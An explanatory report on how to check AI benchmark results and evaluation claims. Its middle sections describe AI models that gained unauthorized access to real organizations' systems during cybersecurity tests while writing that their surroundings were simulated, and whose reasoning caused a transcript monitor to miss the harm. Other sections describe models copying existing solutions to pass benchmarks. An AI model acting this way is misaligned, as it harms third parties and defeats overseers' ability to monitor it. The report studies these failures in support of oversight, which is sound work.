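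Anthropic then ran the same model on the same tasks with six levels of resources. Tripling the strictest limit cut the failures caused by the environment from 5.8% to 2.1% but did not significantly change the score, since most of the stopped attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level the score began to rise, and with no limit it was 6 points higher than under the strictest one. The extra memory let the model use heavier methods, such as installing large software packages. A strict limit therefore favors economical work, which is reasonable to test, but scores from strict and generous limits aren't comparable. Terminal-Bench's developers later used Anthropic's method to reset the limits on time, processing power and memory in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

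### Faults that every rerun repeats

A successful reproduction makes it unlikely that the original number was an accident, but the number can still be wrong. OpenAI and CAIS got similar scores for GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark, but OpenAI estimated in an audit that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A faulty test rejects the same correct repairs whoever runs it, so the two teams' agreement did not reveal the broken tasks.

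Averaging more runs doesn't correct a consistent error. The hypothetical grader described earlier gave a score of 59% instead of 70%. Ten runs of 1,000 attempts each would narrow the 95% margin from three points to one, but the average would still be 11 points too low. Rerunning the evaluation doesn't correct for contamination either, because the model has still memorized the answers.

### The same tasks under another team's settings

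Teams often choose different settings even for simple tests. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and running it takes little more than a prompt. Yet Epoch AI found that four popular software packages for running the test each use a different prompt wording, with default temperatures between 0 and 1. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings.

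Settings matter more when a model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores also rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and length limits.

The largest differences came from the companies that run open models on their servers. Epoch AI tested one such model, GLM-4.6, on GPQA-Diamond through many providers, averaging four runs for each. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, scores were around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others. Besides the cut-off answers mentioned earlier, some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and Epoch AI counted these rejections as failures in this experiment. With gpt-oss, one provider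 never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

A 40-point gap on the same questions does indicate a fault, which in this case was mostly in the providers' service. A team that had tested GLM-4.6 through only one of the bad providers might have concluded that the model was weak at science.

On simple tests, others can usually reproduce developers' published scores. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results with the published scores of eight models, one from each of eight developers, and found no significant differences. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference was only 0.7 points. But Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of two to three points, so a developer could have inflated a score by three points without being detected.

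Rerunning evaluations under common settings can also overturn published conclusions. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested methods meant to improve mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, produced modest gains at best, while gains from training on worked examples held up across benchmarks. Many of the original claims relied on small tests such as AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

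### Reading a gap between two teams

Two teams can report different scores without either having made a mistake. The difference may come from chance, the model version, the scaffold, the provider, the computing limits or the selection of tasks. A reviewer can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. With the Terminus-2 scaffold, GPT-5.4 nano scored 15 points below OpenAI's figure, and switching to Codex closed 14.7 points of that gap. If CAIS had used only Terminus-2, OpenAI would have seemed to have greatly overstated the score.

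The choice of scaffold can reverse a ranking. In the companies' own reports, GPT-5.4 leads Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%. When CAIS ran both with Terminus-2, Claude led by 56.7% to 50.5%. Both results can be correct. A shared scaffold keeps the tools constant, but some models may use those tools badly. A scaffold adapted to each model better shows what that model can do, but a reader can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the scaffold.

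A well-known dispute from 2025 involved several of these causes. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI published its own result of about 10% on April 18, 2025, after the public release of o3 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said at the announcement that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. BusinessGhana noted that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that the gap might have arisen because OpenAI used a better scaffold, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

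The change of problems can't explain the whole 15-point gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among the 290, and o3 had solved none of the other 110, it would still have scored 15.5%. At least a third of the gap must have had another cause.

One possible explanation is that the models were different. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, had tested a preview of o3 in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says that OpenAI later confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. The preview had scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with more, while the public model scored 41% and 53% at its low and medium settings. Outsiders could test the public model, but they could not check the 25% without the preview model and OpenAI's scaffold.

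### A different measurement of the same ability

The easiest way to measure an ability differently is to keep the model's answers and change the grader. Because the answers are identical, luck in the model's attempts can't explain a change in the score.

In the comparison of Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini described earlier, Ballon and colleagues regraded five models' answers to 4,181 mathematics problems. Switching to GPT-5 mini as the grader put Gemini 3 Pro in first place and substantially changed the scores of two other models. GPT-5's total hardly changed, even though the graders disagreed about 338 of its answers, because most of those disagreements cancelled out.

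The disagreements also exposed wrong answer keys. A mathematician had already read every problem statement twice but had not systematically checked the answers. Of the 100 disagreements that experts then examined, 14 involved a faulty problem or key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete answer. GPT-5 mini, which was told to trust the key, marked this answer wrong, while Omni-Judge, the weaker grader, marked it correct for the wrong reasons. If Omni-Judge had also marked it wrong, the graders would have agreed and the experts would not have examined the problem.

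The experts checked only disagreements, so nobody examined the 3,843 GPT-5 answers on which the graders agreed. The separate set of problems with missing pictures, described earlier, suggests that both graders can often make the same mistake. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 of GPT-5's correct objections wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so checking only disagreements would have found just one of the 28.

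Repeating an evaluation with a different grader and a different standard of success tests whether the benchmark measures what people assume it does. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, published a study of whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests would satisfy the people who maintain the software. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs, most of which had passed the tests. The repairs came from saved runs of five models on 95 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each repair. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their reasons.

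Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 points lower than under the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests.

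The adjustment is the Rogan–Gladen correction with specificity set to 100%, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad repair. It also relies on only 47 human repairs, so the 95% range around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%. For this reason alone, an adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. If the maintainers recognized some of the old human repairs and judged them more leniently, the adjusted scores are too low.

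Some of the rejected repairs were false passes, because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions. Passing those repairs was not a grading error, since the tests are only meant to check whether the code works. But because maintainers reject such repairs, a score of 60% does not mean that they could use the model's code for 60% of real problems.

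METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any repair that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 such repairs to 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid repair. By contrast, OpenAI's audit found serious faults in most of the tasks that o3 often failed. Both findings can be true, because a repair that fails a faulty task may still be bad, and METR's 31 repairs were not a random sample. But if METR missed some valid repairs that the tests rejected, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

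In METR's study, each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a repair after a maintainer's comments. The study is therefore not a fair comparison of AI with people, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompting might fix many of the problems. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97% in September 2026, and METR's finding of about half may not apply to models that strong.

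### When the model has changed or disappeared

A rerun needs the original model, and providers often replace or withdraw models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight models described the structure of a prompt, and found that four had become unavailable within ten weeks. The study had also tried a DeepSeek model, which returned no successful result in 27 logged attempts. Sarkar first concluded that the model was inaccessible, but later suspected that the study's own time limit had caused the failures. By then the provider had retired the model, so Sarkar could not establish the cause and withdrew the claim.

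A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked several GPT models for 18 months and found that an undocumented update in November 2024 sharply changed the measured accuracy of one of them within a day. If a rerun after such an update gives a different score, a reviewer can't tell whether the original score was wrong. OpenAI offers fixed versions and says it won't make changes that affect their output, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well it keeps this promise.

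Missing materials can prevent a rerun regardless of the model's version. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences, 69 of which used OpenAI models. Only 18 of those 69 appeared to come with complete code and data, and only five of the 18 had materials complete enough to run. The team could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five, though two seemed partly reproducible.

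An AI grader can also become unavailable. *CARE-MH* (2026) reran benchmarks of mental health advice and got nearly identical results on one of them when it kept the original grader, GPT-4o. On another, MentalChat16K, it replaced retired graders with newer models to see how the scores of the same answers would change. Evaluators can prepare for a grader's retirement by having the old and new graders score the same batch of answers while both are available.

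A team can avoid the problem by keeping a copy of an open model, if it has the hardware to run it. The eight models in Sarkar's study were open, but Sarkar ran them through a commercial service. Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, however, and could resample the results without running any of the models again. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the samples, while the top-ranked model stayed first in only 68%, so the original ranking had reliably identified the worst model but not the best.

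## Searching the saved transcripts

A saved transcript lets a reviewer see how a model passed or failed a task, which neither a score nor a rerun can show. For example, if a model copied its repair for the library task from the project's saved history, a rerun might not reveal this, because the model could solve the task without copying the next time.

### Using AI models to read transcripts

Evaluations now produce far more text than people can read. In July 2026 Anthropic had 141,006 runs to check. At ten minutes per run, one person would have needed almost 12 years of full-time work.

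The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had a similar problem when it looked for cheating in its own evaluations. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a tool that uses AI models to read the transcripts. For each attempt, the tool assembles a readable transcript with the instructions, the model's messages, its tool calls and their results. It adds the attempt's score and information about the intended solution, such as the published repair for a SWE-bench task. With this information, a reviewer might notice that a model submitted the published repair without doing any work that could have led to it.

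The tool also supplies a rubric that lists the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. An "other" category covers anything the rubric's writers did not foresee.

Three different AI models review this material. For each suspected case, the model names the category, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, explains its reasons and lists the relevant message numbers, so a person can check the finding without reading the whole transcript. It can also mark cases where the cheating led directly to a pass, which anyone correcting a score needs to know because a failed attempt to cheat doesn't raise the score.

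The tool then averages the reviewers' confidence scores, and CAISI reports cases with an average of at least 5. If a reviewer that finds nothing counts as zero, a case that two reviewers score 8 and the third misses averages 5.3, so CAISI reports it. A case that one reviewer is certain about and scores 10, but the others miss, averages only 3.3 and goes unreported. This rule removes many false alarms, but it also discards anything that only the best reviewer finds. That could be a significant loss, since the best model in the BenchGuard study found clearly more defects than any of the others. All three reviewers also use the same rubric, so a badly written category could cause them all to miss the same problems.

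Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index after some models were seen copying existing solutions, a separate problem from the benchmark's broken tasks. Rescoring the copied passes as failures would not have fully corrected the results, because a model that copied an answer might also have been able to solve the task. To find out, someone has to block access to the answers and rerun the task, as CAIS did.

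### Anthropic's search for tests connected to the internet

The largest known search of this kind began with OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic started checking its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left some of them connected.

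Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, within a day of starting its search, the company found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before it published the report on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

Reviewers would not have found the incidents from the scores. In the most serious case, the session timed out while the model, Claude Mythos 5, was still working, so it would look like any other failed attempt on a score sheet.

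Sampling would probably have missed the three incidents too, because they involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time. Sampling is a poor way to find a handful of serious cases, though it works well for estimating how common a fault is. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

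The July scan missed a batch of transcripts from tests that had also been connected to the internet. In a September 9 report, Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that this test came from the same partner as the other three.

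The July scan examined transcripts from 141,006 runs, which were only the ones Anthropic then believed could have reached the internet. The fourth incident was outside that set, so a better reviewer would not have caught it. Anthropic discovered this gap while preparing for an outside review. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro had a similar weakness, since its reviewers never looked at the 445 tasks that its filter passed over.

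Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included all of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, records from model training, and logs from AI agents working under other agents. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

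Finding the four known incidents was a useful but small test of the method. A search with a 47% chance of catching any single incident would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search, and they all came from the same partner's tests, so the search might miss an incident that left different traces.

Claude never reviewed the other 472 million transcripts. If a model had reached an outside system but its transcript contained none of the first stage's search terms, the second stage would have missed it. A random check of the unflagged transcripts could have revealed only common failures of the filter. If reviewers had read 100,000 of them and found no incidents, they could have been 95% confident only that the rest contained fewer than about 14,000 incidents.

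False alarms are also a problem when incidents are rare. The four incidents involved seven runs in total. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to sort through about 9,200 false alarms to find those seven. A reviewer that requires stronger evidence before flagging a transcript reduces this work but is more likely to miss a real incident.

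Other organizations' early results deserve the same caution. On August 31, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

### Correcting the explanation

In its July report, Anthropic also tried to explain why the models had acted as they did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such cases, points out that a bad action doesn't prove a model is misaligned, because the model may have had a benign reason. The remedy depends on the reason. If the models mistook real systems for part of an exercise, sealing the test environment and writing clearer instructions might be enough. If they would have done the same knowing the systems were real, the developer also has to change how it trains them.

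In July, Anthropic largely accepted the first explanation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the company described the incidents as mainly an operational failure. Its report also mentioned evidence against this view. At one point, Mythos 5 had written that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, before again reasoning that it was in a simulation.

By August 31, the company was suggesting that the models had been reckless and might have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them carry on. In September it withdrew its original explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

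One reason for the change was a comparison between two readings of the same evidence. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool reply the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the earlier history. The copies judged that 79% of the replies probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% as real. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model was working on its task and ignored the question for 27% of the replies. But it described 72% of them as part of the simulation, so inattention can't explain most of the gap.

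Anthropic also restarted models from saved points in the transcripts. In this method, researchers cut a transcript at a chosen action, edit what the model has just seen, and have the model continue from there many times. They compare these continuations with ones from the unedited transcript. Everything before the edit stays the same, so a consistent difference in behaviour is probably due to the edit.

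Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to its harmful plan. With the original evidence, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations. When the researchers added signs that the target was real, this rose to 88%. Yet the model went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. If it had been acting on an honest belief that the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

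The belief did matter, however. When researchers added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route every time, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The results suggest that the model gave too little weight to strong evidence and stopped only when the evidence left no room for doubt.

Restarting Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another of the incidents, gave different results. This model had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often it kept interacting with the company's systems after each change.

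| What researchers added | Continuations in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none, so clearer rules about permitted targets might have prevented this incident. A reminder of the rules worked less well for Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since.

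The restarts also undermined Anthropic's cautious suggestion in July that more advanced models might respond better when they recognize a real target. In the third incident, an unreleased research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack after recognizing a real company. When researchers restarted the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. The original stop may have been luck, just as a single benchmark run can give a lucky score.

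How lucky this was depends on how closely the model's decisions to stop or continue were linked. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If continuing once made it likely to keep continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

Restarts also have weaknesses. In the longer continuations, another Claude model made up the replies from outside systems, and these may have been unrealistic. The earlier part of the transcript contained the model's questionable behaviour, which may have encouraged more of it. Editing can also affect a model in unintended ways. When researchers inserted a neutral sentence into the research model's reasoning, the model stopped in 14% of continuations instead of 5.5%. AI graders classified most of the results, and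 people could not check them all. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

The revised explanation is better supported than the original but not certain. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being misleading in its reasoning, and says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. The September report also introduced two factual errors. It first said that the research model had entered several neighbouring systems and that some harmful software had stayed online for about 90 minutes. The next day, Anthropic corrected the figures to one system and less than an hour, close to what it had reported in July.

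The new explanation changed Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries. It released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake and has expanded this kind of training. It has also added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release checks.

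One of these new tests simulated the original situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. However, the newer models did so only after writing that their surroundings were fake, which was true in this test.

A related disagreement followed a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The two disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize that they are being tested. Transcripts may not settle the question, because a model can recognize a test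 without writing that down.

### When the written reasoning misleads a reviewer

Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitoring systems would have caught the first three incidents. The system uses an AI model to read transcripts after the fact and flag suspicious actions, and a second stage filters the results. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the most serious incident. When researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the system flagged about 50%. The monitor had classified the actions as harmless because Mythos 5 had written that everything was simulated.

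Anthropic had made much the same mistake in its July analysis. Adding the monitor as a second reviewer would not have corrected it, because the monitor also took the model's explanation too literally.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would have made the monitor miss the research model's incident instead. The monitor flagged that incident only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was causing. None of the model's actions or their results triggered a flag on their own. A reviewer could run the monitor on both versions of each transcript and investigate a flag from either. This would have caught both incidents, but it would take more computing and produce more false alarms.

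Models also leave some of their reasoning out of the transcript. Anthropic tried to look for this missing reasoning with interpretability tools, which search for patterns in a model's internal activity. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in connection with 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), one tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. This might indicate an unstated doubt, but the tool sometimes produces false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Such tools also require access to the model's internal activity, so a reviewer who has only the transcript can't use them.

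People can also make mistakes in a final check. Anthropic's August post describes an automated review of the environments the company uses to train models. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the review's correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. When the post was published, the company was tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

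### METR's investigation

METR's investigation will be a check on both the search and the explanation. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the initial term is eight weeks and the two sides can extend it.

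By October 15, six METR employees had roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings about incidents, and METR can publicly question a redaction. METR had far less access for its recent *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it based solely on the company's internal version of that report.

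METR's list of updates included no findings on the four incidents as of November 23, 2026. The list omits some of METR's larger reports, but no other published account gives a result either. On November 5, METR published a report about how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation of the incidents.

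An earlier METR investigation, of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, was much shorter. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices, mostly on one week of the models' activity. Such a narrow investigation can test an explanation of known events but has little chance of finding incidents from other months.

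The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, beyond access to transcripts, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators could then establish whether a model would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances, and where the behaviour came from. In July, Anthropic said its talks with METR covered access to all the transcripts and the relevant models. With both, METR could restart the models from points it chose itself instead of relying on Anthropic's selection.

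METR's choice of transcripts will matter as much as its experiments. If it rereads only the runs that Anthropic flagged, it may improve the explanation of the four incidents but can't find a fifth. A search with different terms and a different AI reviewer would better test whether Anthropic missed anything. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can examine it, but in July the company withheld the others to protect the affected organizations.

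## Checking a result when the original data cannot be seen

Anyone can read the Mythos 5 transcript because Anthropic published it. But for most evaluation results, outsiders have only the published scores and the accompanying text.

### Why the data may be out of reach

Some developers keep their test questions secret to prevent contamination. After finding contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said it would keep investing in privately written tests. But secrecy stops outsiders from checking the questions and answers. Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have noticed the errors first.

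Transcripts may be confidential, like most of those from Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, or they may not exist. Anthropic says it "generally" stores records of its benchmark runs, so some runs may have no record.

Reviewers may also lack access to the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and another model in June 2026. When the government lifted the controls, Mythos 5 became available again only to a limited group of approved organizations. The research model in the third incident was a prototype that Anthropic does not plan to release, so outsiders may never be able to test it.

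Sometimes a reviewer sees the data but can't publish the details. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Readers therefore can't check METR's conclusion against the internal data that was available to METR.

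### A request for the logs

On August 10, 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic to publish the logs of its three incidents and to answer 17 questions.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), members of Congress questioned Anthropic's explanation that the models had believed they were in a simulation. They noted that the public evidence for this seemed to be the models' own written reasoning, and cited Anthropic's earlier finding that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the explanation in any other way. A month later, after running such tests, Anthropic withdrew the explanation. The members of Congress had no transcripts, but they could see from the report alone that the conclusion was stronger than the evidence for it.

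Anthropic replied on August 24 without releasing the logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said it did not fully answer most of the questions. Among other things, Casar wanted to know which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Casar's office says OpenAI had not released the logs of its Hugging Face incident either (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

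The question about coverage mattered because the July report described the 141,006 runs only as ones in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If only 1,000 runs had a working connection, the rate among those would be one in 167. The report does not include enough information to choose between these rates.

A week after Casar's second letter, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which was in transcripts outside the 141,006 it had searched. Casar could not have found the incident from the published report, but anyone reading a report of a search can ask what the search left out.

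Casar also objected to the reply's claim that the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would have prevented the behaviour. Nobody outside the company could test this claim without the logs. In September, Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, the cybersecurity safeguards on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three original incidents, and a separate system for blocking dangerous autonomous actions would have blocked two. Only one of the incidents has a public transcript, so outsiders still have to take most of this on trust.

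### Scores that cannot occur

A reviewer who has only a score can at least check whether it is arithmetically possible. Nick Brown and James Heathers devised a test for this called GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. It works because an average of whole numbers can take only certain values.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. A model that passes 404 tasks scores 80.8%, and one that passes 405 scores 81.0%. In one article, OpenAI gave the top score as 80.9%, which would require 404.5 passes. The previous best score in that article, 74.9%, would require 374.5.

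Neither figure can therefore come from a single run over all 500 tasks, but both may still be correct. If a model passed 404 tasks in one run and 405 in another, its average would be 80.9%. Averaging any larger number of runs could also give a score that rounds to 80.9%. A single run that left out two tasks could too, since 403 passes out of 498 rounds to the same figure. OpenAI's article doesn't explain how either score was computed. A note giving the number of runs and tasks would clear this up.

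The test can also miss real errors. If someone mistyped the last digit of a score from a single run over 500 tasks, GRIM would catch five of the nine possible mistakes, the ones that produce an odd digit. If a faulty grader wrongly passed 20 tasks, the score would rise four points to another possible value, and GRIM would detect nothing.

GRIM also becomes weaker as benchmarks get larger. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, so each is worth about 0.14 points and most scores with one decimal place are possible. In the Center for AI Safety's SWE-Bench Pro rerun, described earlier, GPT-5.4 mini scored 50.7% with Codex. A single run of all 731 tasks can't produce that score, since 370 passes would give 50.6% and 371 would give 50.8%. Here too, averaging several runs or leaving out a few tasks would explain the score. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so every score with one decimal place is possible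 and GRIM can't catch errors unless the score has more digits.

Brown and Heathers first tried the test on 71 psychology articles. The Institute for PR, a public relations research organization, reports that about half of the articles contained at least one impossible average. When Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 of them, they received nine sets and found at least one reporting error in each. The Institute stresses that the test shows only whether an average is possible. It can therefore miss a wrong average, and it cannot distinguish a typing error from fraud.

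### Numbers that have to agree

A report with several figures gives a reviewer more to check. Suppose a benchmark has 300 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, and a model scores 90% on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. The model passed 270 + 120 = 390 of the 500 tasks, or 78%. If another table gives its overall score as 81%, the report contains an error or an unexplained difference in method.

Similar checks work for systems that sort items into two groups, such as an AI monitor that looks for cheating in transcripts. Suppose the monitor reads 1,100 transcripts, 100 with cheating and 1,000 without. Its developer reports an accuracy of 0.8464, a sensitivity of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.4894. F1 combines sensitivity and precision.

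A reader can work backwards from these figures. The sensitivity means that the monitor caught 81 of the 100 cheating cases. The accuracy means that it judged 931 of the 1,100 transcripts correctly, so it must have cleared 850 of the honest ones and wrongly flagged 150. The F1 score then has to be

2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) = 162 / 331 = 0.4894

where 19 is the number of cheating cases it missed. If the developer had reported an F1 score of 0.55, the figures could not all be right. The numbers in this example come from *mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes a free program that automates such checks.

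*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023), which sets out the method, points out that the checks are pure arithmetic, so chance can't cause a false alarm. A contradiction proves that either a reported score or the reviewer's assumption about the experiment is wrong. In practice, the assumption is often the less reliable of the two. A reviewer who assumed that 80.9% came from a single run would have found a contradiction where there may be no mistake. The program can therefore also test scores averaged over several datasets, for four common measures.

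Psychologists use a program called statcheck to look for errors in significance tests. Articles usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the third, so the program extracts all three from the text, recalculates the p-value and flags any mismatch. For example, a t statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.036. If the article reports 0.018, that may be an error, or the test may have been one-sided, which halves the p-value. The Oxford Internet Institute found that few benchmark studies use statistical methods to compare models, so a program like statcheck would have little to check in many AI evaluations.

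### What patient data revealed

These checks find some errors, but they can't show how many remain. Trials submitted to the medical journal *Anaesthesia* provide a rough estimate for its field. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at the journal, examined 526 randomized trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle obtained spreadsheets of each patient's measurements for 153 of them, and had only the manuscript and other documents, such as the trial's registered plan, for the other 373.

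*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets of individual patient data (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). "False" covered impossible values and incorrect calculations as well as copied or invented data, so some of these cases were probably honest mistakes. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false data would have justified retracting it after publication, and counted 40 among the trials with spreadsheets and three among the rest.

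The spreadsheets helped because they contained far more numbers. A typical paper summarizes the patients' starting condition in about ten averages, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle could sort the columns and look for repeated sequences. In one trial, nobody noticed the repetitions until the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then said a medical student had made up the data.

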